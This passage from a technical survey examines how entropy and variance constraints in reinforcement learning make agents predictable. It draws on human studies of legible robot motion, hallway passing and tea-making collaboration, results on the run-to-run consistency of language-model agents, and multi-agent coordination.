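At any single step, the entropy is a concave function of the probability of choosing action a, so it is lowest when that probability is 0 or 1, just as with the entropy rate. But the limit has to hold at every step, so it applies to the maximum of these functions, which can be smallest at a probability between 0 and 1. In another example from the paper, one action spreads the agent over five states after one step, and the other does so after two steps. Either action alone reaches an entropy of $\log 5 = 1.609$ at some point. If the agent chooses between them with a fair coin toss, only half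 the probability is spread over the five states at a time, and the entropy never exceeds 1.498.

Memory can also lower entropy. In an example with five states, every memoryless strategy reaches an entropy of at least 0.77, while one that alternates between two actions stays below 0.73. Akshay and colleagues prove that the agent never needs to remember its own path, because it can choose its action probabilities using only its current state and the current distribution over all states. Some problems still require random choices.

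The proof that this problem is NP-hard translates a logic puzzle into a control problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every one of a set of clauses, where each clause has three options and is satisfied if at least one holds. Each variable becomes a starting state from which the agent moves to "true" or "false" for that variable, and each clause becomes a starting state from which it moves to one of the clause's three options. Nearly all the probability starts on the variables. If an assignment satisfies every clause, the clauses' probability can go to states already reached from the variables. Otherwise some of it must go to empty states, which raises the entropy. A fast method for keeping entropy low would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do in general.

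The proof also covers approximate answers, but only extremely accurate ones. The rise in entropy it guarantees is around $e^{-10{,}000}$ nats or less, so it doesn't rule out a fast method that is accurate to 0.01 nats.

Akshay and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees an upper limit on entropy when it finds a solution. It searches for a strategy and a region, bounded by linear inequalities, that the agent's distribution never leaves. Such a region is convex, which can make the limit much too loose. For example, an agent that moves deterministically along a path of five squares in a grid world always has zero entropy. But a convex region that contains the five distributions placing the agent on a single square also contains their even mixture, which has entropy $\log 5$, so the algorithm can't guarantee a lower limit. In the four-state example, it guaranteed 1.324, although 1.091 is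 achievable.

This is consistent with the result that a deterministic policy can minimise the entropy rate, because the two entropies differ. In the four-state example, the agent has no choices left after the first step, so its entropy rate is 0.615 whatever it does in state 1, and both deterministic strategies minimise it. Choosing a with probability 7/10 helps only an onlooker who knows the strategy and the time but never sees the agent.

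## Limits on the variance of actions and returns

If the two lanes of the busy corridor were ten times further apart, the entropy of the robot's position would stay the same, but its variance would be a hundred times larger. Variance depends on distance, so it only makes sense for numerical quantities, such as speeds, steering angles and rewards.

Reinforcement learning methods can limit the variance of actions, per-step rewards or returns. In the table, $\bar a$ is the mean action, $\bar r$ is the mean reward per step and $G$ is the return.

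| Variance of | Formula | Example | What a low value makes predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| actions | $\mathbb E[(a-\bar a)^2]$ | a car steers 5° left or right at random: 25 | conduct |
| reward at each step | $\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,(r(s,a)-\bar r)^2$ | a machine earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise: 0.25 | outcome, from step to step |
| return | $\mathbb E[(G-\mathbb E\,G)^2]$ | a run earns 10 or 5 with equal probability: 6.25 | outcome, from run to run |

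All three fall as behaviour or results become steadier, unlike the variance of an agent's action probabilities, which rises as the agent concentrates on one action.

### Action variance in a pool of agents

Adelman and Olivares-Nadal (2024), in *Measurized Markov Decision Processes*, give a bound on action variance for a large pool of identical, cooperating agents. A measurised decision process treats the distribution of agents over states as a single state $\nu$. The controller chooses a rule $\varphi$ that gives the action probabilities in each original state. If no random shock affects all the agents at once, $\nu$ and $\varphi$ determine the next distribution exactly. The controller therefore knows the spread of actions in advance and can limit it in every period:

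$$\mathbb E_{\nu,\varphi}[a^2] - \big(\mathbb E_{\nu,\varphi}[a]\big)^2 \le \theta.$$

Adelman and Olivares-Nadal offer this as an illustration and did not test it. Like a norm floor, the bound can penalise sensible responses, because the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[a\mid s]\big).$$

The first part is randomness within a state, and the second is the response to different states. Suppose half the cars in a fleet stop at a red light while the other half drive at 10 metres per second. The variance is 25, all of it because the cars obey the lights. If the variance is limited to $\theta = 16$, the two speeds can differ by at most 8 metres per second, so the cars at red lights might drive through at 2 metres per second. Limiting only the randomness within a state would avoid this.

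The bound also applies to the variance across agents within each period, not to changes in an agent's behavior between periods. If every car in the fleet stops in one period and drives at full speed in the next, the variance within each period is zero.

### Penalties on jerky control

A designer can limit changes over time by penalising the difference between successive actions, for example by subtracting $w\,(a_t-a_{t-1})^2$ from the reward. Suppose a motor receives ten commands, five of −1 and five of +1. Their variance is 1 in any order, but the squared changes add up to 4 if the five negative commands come first and 36 if the signs alternate. The state has to include the previous action, because the penalty depends on it.

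*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2021) uses a related method that adds two penalties to the training loss, one on differences between actions in consecutive states and one on differences between actions in similar states. On a real quadrotor drone, the smoother controller reduced power consumption by almost 80%. The experiments measured smoothness and power, but not whether people found the drone easier to anticipate.

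### The variance of reward at each step

Expanding the square in the per-step formula gives

$$V(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a)^2 - \Big(\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a)\Big)^2.$$

The first term is linear in the occupancy measure, and the second is minus the square of a linear function, so $V$ is concave. *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) contains the same algebra in matrix form, with a negative semi-definite matrix of rank one in the quadratic part. If the reward is random even given the state and action, $V$ gains another linear term and stays concave. An upper limit on a concave function, such as $V$ or entropy, generally gives a nonconvex set.

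In the earlier two-room example, the robot earns 1 per step in room 1 and nothing in room 2. If it spends a share $q$ of its time in room 1, then $V = q(1-q)$. A limit of 0.1 on $V$ is the same constraint as the earlier norm floor of 0.8 on the robot's two actions, and it has the same trap. Up to a constant, the shadow reward is $-(r-\bar r)^2$, which favours rewards close to the current average. If the robot spends 40% of its time in room 1, its average reward is 0.4, so the shadow reward is −0.36 in room 1 and −0.16 in room 2, which pushes the robot towards the room that earns nothing.

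However, this constraint is easier to handle than a norm floor in general, because it has rank one and all its curvature comes from the mean reward. If we fix the mean at $m$, the limit $V \le v$ becomes $\sum d\,r^2 \le v + m^2$, which is linear in $d$. When the transition probabilities are known, a designer can solve an ordinary constrained problem for each of many values of $m$ and keep the best solution. In the two-room example, this search yields the policy of staying in room 1 forever, which earns full reward with no variance.

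*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar technique for other measures of per-step risk, such as the average of the worst 10% of rewards. Its constraints also become linear once one extra number per constraint is fixed. Under Slater's condition, strong duality then holds, and the algorithm can train the policy with PPO while adjusting the extra numbers and the multipliers.

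### The same occupancy measure, different returns

Per-step variance limits return variance. The return is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times a weighted average of the rewards in a run, and the squared deviation of an average is at most the average squared deviation. So

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \frac{V(d_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in the east wing and 0.5 in the west wing, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One robot tosses a coin at the start and stays in the wing it picks. Another tosses a coin at every step. On average, both spend half their time in each wing, and both have a per-step variance of 0.0625. The first robot's return is either 10 or 5, so its variance is 6.25, which equals the bound. The second robot's return has a variance of 0.33, because high and low rewards mostly cancel out.

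The bound can also be very loose. The hospital robot that always goes left alternates between rewards of 1 and 0, so its per-step variance is 0.249, but every run earns the same return.

The two coin-tossing robots have the same occupancy measure but different variances of return, so no function of that measure can give the variance. Shadow rewards computed from visit counts therefore can't limit this variance unless the state also records the reward so far.

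### Why the Bellman equation fails

Mean-variance reinforcement learning maximises $\mathbb E[G]-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$, where $G$ is the return, or maximises the mean return under a limit on its variance. The Bellman equation assumes that the best action depends only on what can still happen from the current state. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a small example that shows why this assumption fails for mean-variance objectives.

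An agent can stop immediately and earn nothing, or continue. If it continues, it receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the variance of the total must be zero. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the opposite for the second, so its total is always 1. An agent that sees only its current state can't do this, so it has to stop immediately and earn nothing.

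The better agent turns down a reward of 1 whenever it has been lucky. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that, more generally, mean-variance objectives can make an agent seek losses after unexpectedly large gains. The better agent also becomes harder to predict for anyone who can't see its earlier rewards. To them, its second choice looks like a fair coin toss, with an entropy of 0.693, even though the total reward never varies.

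Randomness can help under a variance limit too. In another of their examples, action a always earns 0, and action b earns a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. If the variance may be at most 0.5, a deterministic policy must choose a. Choosing b with probability 0.29 and a otherwise just meets the limit and earns 0.29 on average. Xia and Yu (2025) prove in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that with a variance penalty instead of a limit, some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal.

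### A puzzle hidden in the variance limit

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy's return has at least a given mean and at most a given variance. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

The proof turns a list of numbers into a decision process. With probability 1/2, the run ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to add or subtract it. The variance is zero only if the total is always 0, so the agent must choose signs that make the numbers cancel. For 3, 5 and 8 it can choose $3+5-8$, but for 3, 5 and 9 no choice works. A fast general method for limiting variance would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

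Subset-sum puzzles are hard mainly when the numbers are large. If rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, the agent can add its running total to the state. With 100 steps and rewards between −10 and 10, there are at most 2,001 possible totals for each original state. The mean of the total and the mean of its square are linear in the frequencies of these larger states. Mannor and Tsitsiklis divide the possible means into short intervals and use linear programming to minimise the mean square in each one. This gives an approximate solution to any chosen accuracy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the rewards.

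The problem is harder when policies can depend only on the time and the current state. In that case, it remains NP-hard even when all the rewards are small.

### Guessing the mean

Xia and Yu avoid the square of the mean by guessing it. The variance of $G$ is the smallest value of $\mathbb E[(G-y)^2]$ over all numbers $y$, and the minimum is at $y=\mathbb E[G]$. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

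1. Fix a guess $y$ and find the policy that maximises $\mathbb E[G-\beta(G-y)^2]$. The state includes how much of $y$ the agent still has to earn, so ordinary dynamic programming works.
2. Replace $y$ with the mean return of the new policy.

The algorithm never makes the objective worse and stops after finitely many rounds, but it may stop at a local optimum. Suppose an agent can choose a guaranteed reward of 0 or 1, with $\beta=2$. If the first guess is $y=0$, choosing 0 scores 0 and choosing 1 scores $1-2=-1$. The agent chooses 0, which confirms the guess, and turns down a guaranteed gain because it differs from that guess. In Xia and Yu's experiments, the algorithm always found the global optimum in portfolio and queueing problems, but only local optima in inventory management.

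### Variance penalties in wire manufacturing

Dynamic programming needs a model of the environment. Without one, an agent has to estimate the variance from experience, often with a second critic. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li et al., 2026) replaces this critic with a simpler statistic. The method tracks how much the agent's estimate of each action's value has varied around its running average during training, and subtracts $\beta$ times this variation from the value.

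This is a proxy for return variance. The convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay bounded, so it would hold even if the proxy were unrelated to the true variance. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

In the most realistic task, an agent adjusts the heater's current and voltage in a simulated production line for superconducting wire. The reward depends on the critical current, the most current the wire can carry without resistive loss. Each row of the table covers ten training runs with 40 test runs each.

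| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Mean critical current (amperes) | Its standard deviation late in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 339.7 | 55.4 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 332.7 | 28.2 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 318.3 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 322.6 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 329.3 | 21.3 |

At $\beta = 0.01$, the standard deviation of the return fell by 63% and the mean return by 4%. The average of the worst 10% of runs rose from 50.77 to 52.55, so the penalty didn't reduce the spread only by removing the best runs. A weight of 0.1 gave the same spread with a slightly higher mean.

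At $\beta=1$, the agent's actions were nearly constant, but its returns varied more than at $\beta=0.01$. Each action changes the heater's settings, so a constant action may keep pushing them towards their limits, where the simulator adds more noise.

Panda and colleagues fitted the wire's average response to 58,240 real measurements, but they specified the noise themselves. They made the noise grow near the limits of the settings and after abrupt changes, so there was a low-noise region for the agent to find. The result also depended on the size of the adjustments, with the best reduction in standard deviation falling from 63% to 13% when each adjustment was a third larger.

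*Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR* (2026) derives exact formulas for the variance of the return in linear systems with quadratic costs, so a designer who knows the system can compute this variance without using a proxy.

Measures of spread other than variance may be easier to train with. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared nine measures in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* and found that those based on variance led to unstable updates. One of the more reliable alternatives was the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent runs. Variance is half the average *squared* difference, so a few extreme runs can dominate it. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 but the Gini deviation only by 10.

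### Steady deliveries by erratic routes

Suppose a hospital robot can supply one of two wards. Four equally long corridors lead to Ward A, which accepts every delivery, earning the robot 0.5 each time. Ward B has only one corridor, and a delivery there earns 1 if someone is present to sign for it and 0 if not. Nobody is present half the time, at random. The table compares three policies over ten trips, without discounting.

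| Policy | Route entropy per trip | Reward variance per trip | Mean return | Return variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A, random corridor | 1.386 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ward A, same corridor | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ward B | 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 |

Three hospital delivery robots follow different policies. The first completes the same number of deliveries to ward A on every run, but it chooses among four corridors at random, so a porter can't tell which one it will use. The second completes as many deliveries to ward A and always uses the same corridor. The third always takes the same route to ward B, but the number of deliveries it completes varies from run to run. A mean-variance objective rejects only the third policy, and a penalty on route entropy rejects only the first, so both are needed to single out the second.

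Panda and colleagues saw a similar conflict in a grid world with a frozen zone in the middle. Rewards in the zone are random but no worse on average, so an agent without a variance penalty walks straight through. An agent trained with an older method that uses a second critic learned to go around the zone along the bottom edge, but its paths became longer and more variable. An agent trained with their own method also avoided the zone, and it concentrated its visits along one route to the goal.

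## What predictability does for people who work with an agent

A porter who meets a delivery robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on, and perhaps which door it is heading for, but not its whole path. Someone who hands a task to a software agent mostly needs to know whether it will succeed. Low entropy can make these things easier to predict, but only if the person knows or can learn what the agent usually does.

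### Predictable motion and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for each. Both use a cost $C[\xi]$, which measures how inefficient the observer would consider a trajectory $\xi$, for example its length. The predictability score is

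$$\text{predictability}(\xi) = e^{-C[\xi]},$$

so the most predictable trajectory is the most efficient one. For legibility, suppose the observer has watched the robot move from its start $S$ to a point $Q$. If $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of reaching goal $G$ from $Q$, the observer gives each goal the probability

$$P(G\mid S\to Q)\ \propto\ P(G)\,e^{V_G(S)-V_G(Q)}.$$

The exponent is the progress the robot has made towards $G$. Legibility is the average probability of the true goal $G^*$ over a trajectory of duration $T$, with more weight on the early part:

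$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^*\mid S\to\xi(t))\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int (T-t)\,dt}.$$

The two scores can conflict. Suppose a robot is crossing a lobby 4 metres deep to reach the right-hand one of two doors that are 2 metres apart. It starts opposite the midpoint between them. It can drive straight to the door, or swing out so that halfway across it is a metre to the right of the straight path. The table uses path length in metres as the cost and assumes a steady forward speed.

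| Route | Length | Predictability | Probability of the right-hand door, halfway across | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4.12 m | 0.016 | 61% | 0.58 |
| Swinging out | 4.56 m | 0.010 | 76% | 0.65 |

A penalty on the entropy rate treats these routes the same, because a robot that always takes the same route has zero entropy whichever one it takes. The penalty may also miss the visitor's main uncertainty, because a visitor who can't see the delivery order doesn't know which door the robot will use.

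### How much exaggeration people accept

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. People rated the predictable motions 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the legible ones on a seven-point scale. They identified the target sooner with the legible motions, scoring 6.75 on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, compared with 5.73 for the predictable motions and 2.5 for random guessing. Both effects were small, with the type of motion explaining about 2% of the variation in each measure.

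HERB was an exception, because people found its legible motion at least as expected as its predictable one. The researchers asked five other people how HERB would reach for the object, and each described a different path. One thought its large hand would have to avoid the other object, and another thought it would push against that object for support. A planner that minimises a single cost function can't match all these expectations.

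In a second experiment, with 320 recruits, the dot's path ranged from straight to heavily exaggerated. Exaggeration helped people guess the target up to a moderate level, but going further did not help more. The path explained about 20% of the variation in this experiment. Another 90 people then saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident of the right answer with moderate exaggeration than with the straight path or the most extreme one, and the extreme path often made them think the dot was heading for neither object. The legibility formula does not account for this because it is based on the assumption that the robot is going to one of the listed goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore maximise legibility subject to $C[\xi]\le\beta$, a limit on how unexpected the motion may be.

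### Making tea with a robot

In these experiments people only watched, but in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motion. Functional motion reached the cup without collisions but often took a strange route.

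When two cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference. Filling an order also took slightly less time with legible motion, but the difference was not significant. Some participants guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to make sure. Twelve people preferred the legible motion overall, although ratings of trust and safety did not differ significantly between the two kinds of motion.

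A fixed trajectory can still confuse people, as the functional motion did. Its planner uses random sampling, but the researchers chose one trajectory in advance for each cup, so every participant saw the same movements. Participants still said the robot was "picking a cup at random" or that it "tricked me".

The order of the cups was also fixed across all three test rounds, so by the third round anyone who remembered it could have predicted every cup. Only one participant noticed, and that person identified the cup almost immediately, even with the functional motion. The low entropy of the sequence made no difference for the other 17.

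Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion, probably because it made their task easier. In a follow-up, 16 people watched videos without having to guess the goal, and about 70% said the predictable motion was closer to what they expected. So when people call a robot predictable, they may mean that it was easy to work with.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

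In a narrow hallway, a pedestrian can usually tell where a robot is going, but needs to know on which side it will pass. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested this with 45 people, who walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide while a robot came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot:

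- One signalled its destination by driving straight towards the end of the hallway. In this setting, the straight path is both the most predictable and the most legible with respect to the destination.
- One signalled a passing side that the researchers had assigned at random, and kept to it.
- One signalled the side that it expected the person not to choose, and updated this as they moved.
- One, called Social Momentum, exaggerated whichever passing side was already emerging.
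- One only avoided collisions and signalled nothing.

The second column of the table shows how long before their closest approach the robot and the person were already on course to pass at a comfortable distance. The robot's share is the part of the avoidance it did itself. Competence and discomfort are ratings on nine-point scales.

| Robot signals | Conflict resolved before passing | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence | Discomfort |
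|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging side (Social Momentum) | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Side the person is not expected to choose | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Random side, then fixed | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People could not predict which side the robot would choose at random. Yet they resolved the conflict more than a second earlier with this robot than with the one that signalled its destination, because it showed its choice early. They also changed speed less abruptly. Local custom doesn't explain the advantage, since the robot that chose at random followed the usual passing side in only about half of encounters, compared with 81% for the robot that signalled its destination.

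Goyal and colleagues then repeated the test with 45 other people, who listened to a recording and answered questions about it while walking. Social Momentum still resolved conflicts 2.35 seconds before passing, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that signalled nothing. These distracted participants rated all the robots about the same, so asking people how a robot moves may miss its effects on how they walk.

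The participants were mostly young people from one university, and the robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second. The researchers also chose the measure of conflict resolution after collecting the data. When they asked participants how quickly they could tell where the robot was going, the answers did not differ significantly between robots. But the robots still ranked in the same order on conflict resolution when the researchers changed the definition of a comfortable distance.

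### Low entropy and low surprise

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call an agent predictable if its next state is easy to predict "for standard inference algorithms". Such an algorithm learns from the agent's past behaviour, but a person meeting a robot for the first time has to rely on ideas about efficiency, likely goals and good manners. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) therefore defines predictability relative to $p_H$, a model of what people expect.

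The difference between the two can be written as a formula. If a robot follows trajectory $\xi$ with probability $p(\xi)$, the person's average surprise is

$$-\sum_\xi p(\xi)\log p_H(\xi) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_H).$$

The first term is the entropy of the robot's behaviour. The second measures how far the person's expectations are from that behaviour. An entropy penalty lowers the first term but may raise the second.

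Suppose a visitor expects a robot to take one of two direct routes, with a probability of 47.5% each, or a strange detour, with a probability of 5%. A robot that always takes the detour has zero entropy, but the visitor's surprise on the first encounter is $-\log 0.05 = 3.0$ nats. A robot that chooses between the direct routes by tossing a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, but the visitor's surprise is only 0.74 nats. With experience the order can reverse, because the visitor can learn that the first robot always takes the detour but can't learn to predict a fair coin toss.

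Low entropy is most useful to people who see the same agent often and pay attention to it, such as hospital staff. For one-off visitors, matching their expectations matters more. Even repeated contact may not be enough, since only one of 18 people in the tea experiment noticed a sequence of four cups that repeated twice.

The experiments on norm floors and entropy-rate penalties described earlier included no human participants. Other trained agents or a neural network did the forecasting, so how much these constraints help people is still an open question.

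Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by having people share a hallway with robots trained with and without an entropy-rate penalty, as in the study by Goyal and colleagues, and measuring how early each conflict is resolved. They would need to test people on their first encounter and again after many, because according to the formula, the benefit should grow with experience.

### When an update breaks expectations

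People also form expectations of software. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies teams in which a person makes the final decision after seeing an AI system's recommendation. To decide well, the person has to learn when the system tends to be wrong.

An update can undo this learning even if it makes the system more accurate. Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases, and all its errors are in a type of case that its user recognises. The user checks those cases and corrects every error, so the team is right every time. An update then raises the system's accuracy to 90%, but the remaining errors are in cases where the user has learned to trust it. If the user keeps the same habits, the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

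Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports an experiment in which people worked with a simulated AI system. After 75 rounds, an update changed the system in a way that conflicted with what users had learned, and the team's performance dropped. Microsoft's researchers also found that developers can sometimes make an update more compatible with users' expectations without losing much accuracy. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), teams eventually return to their earlier level of performance as users learn how the new version behaves.

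The old and new versions can both be deterministic, so an entropy constraint on each would not prevent the drop. These users need something closer to a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one, like the reference constraints described earlier. The limit would have to cover the cases where they rely on the system, because a policy that changes little on average can still change a lot in one of them.

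### Language-model agents from run to run

Users of language-model agents face a more basic problem, since the same agent may succeed at a task today and fail at it tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The researchers turned off random token sampling where the models allowed it, but small numerical differences between runs remained.

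If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2p-1)^2 = 2\,\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]-1.$$

The right-hand side is a rescaled version of the squared ℓ2 norm used in a norm floor, applied to the probabilities of success and failure. It is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. Since it is calculated separately for each task, it doesn't penalise an agent for handling different tasks differently.

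Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. The first always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks, and the second has a 60% chance at every task.

| Agent | Average success | Outcome consistency | Tasks solved five times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks every time | 60% | 1.00 | 60% |
| Varies from run to run | 60% | 0.04 | 8% |

A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent but can't learn this about the second. Small samples make agents look more consistent than they are. With only five runs per task, for example, the second agent would score 0.23 on average.

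Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though accuracy rose steadily. Besides consistency, the reliability score covers how well agents handle faults and rephrased instructions, and how well they estimate their own success.

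The agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. For example, one run might read a file, edit it and run a test, while another runs the test first and then reads and edits the file. The mix of actions is identical, but turning one sequence into the other takes two changes, so their sequence score is only 0.33. A reviewer auditing the agent's work would need to follow a new procedure each time.

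*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates randomness in the model from two other causes of this variation, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's plan between runs. Lowering the entropy of an agent's choices can't clarify an ambiguous instruction, and may just make the agent choose the same wrong interpretation every time.

An inconsistent agent would still be manageable if it could warn users of its failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Average confidence was closer to the success rate in recent models than in older ones, but a user can't tell from an average which results to check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

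### Complacency and rigid habits

People may stop checking an agent once they can forecast what it will do. A porter has to look every time if a robot takes the left corridor on 80% of trips, but looking seems pointless if it does so on 99.9%. On the one trip in a thousand when the robot goes another way, it may meet a porter who is pushing a bed and not watching. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research showing that people often trust automated systems too much and often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

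Making an agent more random is a poor way to keep people alert, because unpredictability can also lead people to trust it too much. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some participants responded to an AI partner's unexpected decisions by limiting its options, but others kept relying on it because they thought it might have seen something they had missed. A couple of people in the tea experiment rated the robot with the erratic arm as the most intelligent of the three.

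Fixed behavior can also make an agent a worse partner when circumstances change. In the hallway, the robot that kept to its assigned side resolved conflicts about as early as the one that adapted its side to the pedestrian, but people found it less competent and less comfortable to walk near. One participant complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues say that a software agent that always follows the same steps is easier to audit but may cope less well with unexpected obstacles. Giving the same answer every time is also a defect in brainstorming, where people want new ideas.

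*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends that a robot behave more predictably as its uncertainty grows, and that it give way or ask for clarification if its motion can't resolve the ambiguity. For example, a delivery robot could always stop and give way when it can't tell which side a porter will pass on. It would stop at different places on every trip, which can raise its measured entropy, but a porter who knows the rule can predict what it will do.

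## Predictability among partner agents and opponents

Suppose two self-driving cars meet on a narrow road, and each has to steer to its own left or right. If both steer left or both steer right, they pass and each gets a reward of 1. Otherwise they block each other and get 0.

| Policies | Payoff to each car | Entropy of each car's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both always keep right | 1 | 0 |
| Both toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.693 |
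| One always keeps right, the other always left | 0 | 0 |

Cars that share a habit do better than cars that toss coins, but cars with incompatible habits do worse. As with the two users who shared access points, a constraint on each car's predictability can't distinguish the top row from the bottom one.

Learning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the cars start with incompatible habits, each can learn from a failed encounter to use the other side. But if both switch, they block each other again, and this can go on forever, because each car has learned the right response to a policy the other no longer follows. Researchers call this non-stationarity. The other agents are part of each agent's environment, so the environment changes whenever they learn.

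Some randomness breaks the cycle. If each car switches sides with probability 1/2 after a failure, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them switches, so they find a common side after two more attempts on average. Once they have, randomness only causes more blockages.

### Rewards for being foreseeable

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, reward agents for behaving as their neighbours expect ("ELIGN" stands for expectation alignment). Each agent $i$ learns a model $f_i$ that predicts its next observation from its current observation and action. Its extra reward at each step is

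$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\big\|o'_{i\cap j}-f_i(o_{i\cap j},a_i)\big\|,$$

where $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of agents within view (including $i$ itself), $o_{i\cap j}$ is the part of the scene that both $i$ and $j$ can see, and $o'_{i\cap j}$ is the same part one step later. The reward is highest when the prediction error is zero. Ideally the formula would use neighbour $j$'s own model, but agent $i$ has no access to it and uses its own as a stand-in.

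In the main tests, simulated particles had to occupy a set of goals and could see only nearby objects. The table gives the mean reward and its standard error over five seeds. The curiosity agents earned a bonus for prediction errors, the opposite of what ELIGN rewards.

| Team | Task reward only | Curiosity (better of two versions) | Predictable to itself | Predictable to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
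| 3 identical agents | 139 ± 14 | 134 ± 8 | 156 ± 5 | 141 ± 8 |
| 5 identical agents | 460 ± 22 | 497 ± 11 | 498 ± 10 | 489 ± 21 |
| 4 agents of two kinds | 284 ± 13 | 286 ± 10 | 292 ± 9 | 312 ± 11 |
| 6 agents of two kinds | 617 ± 25 | 703 ± 19 | 647 ± 23 | 639 ± 29 |

The gains in the smaller teams are not much larger than the errors, and in the larger teams curiosity did as well or better. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents with different sizes and speeds are harder to predict, so the reward misleads them.

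Like the surrogate entropy described earlier, the formula takes the action as given, so a car that chooses at random at every encounter could still earn the full reward. Even so, there is some evidence that the agents' choices became better coordinated. When Ma and colleagues placed agents at equal distances from all the goals, those trained with the reward headed for different goals, while those trained without it moved towards the same one.

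### Partners who have never met

Agents that train together can settle on habits that other agents don't know. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) call these habits "handshakes" in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. An agent that relies on handshakes is predictable to its training partner but may be useless to an agent it hasn't trained with.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They earn 1 if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Because they can't tell the levers apart, they have to guess, and they earn 0.1 on average. If one lever is worth only 0.9, strangers who guess among the other nine match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They can earn 0.9 by both choosing the worse lever, since it is the only one that both can identify.

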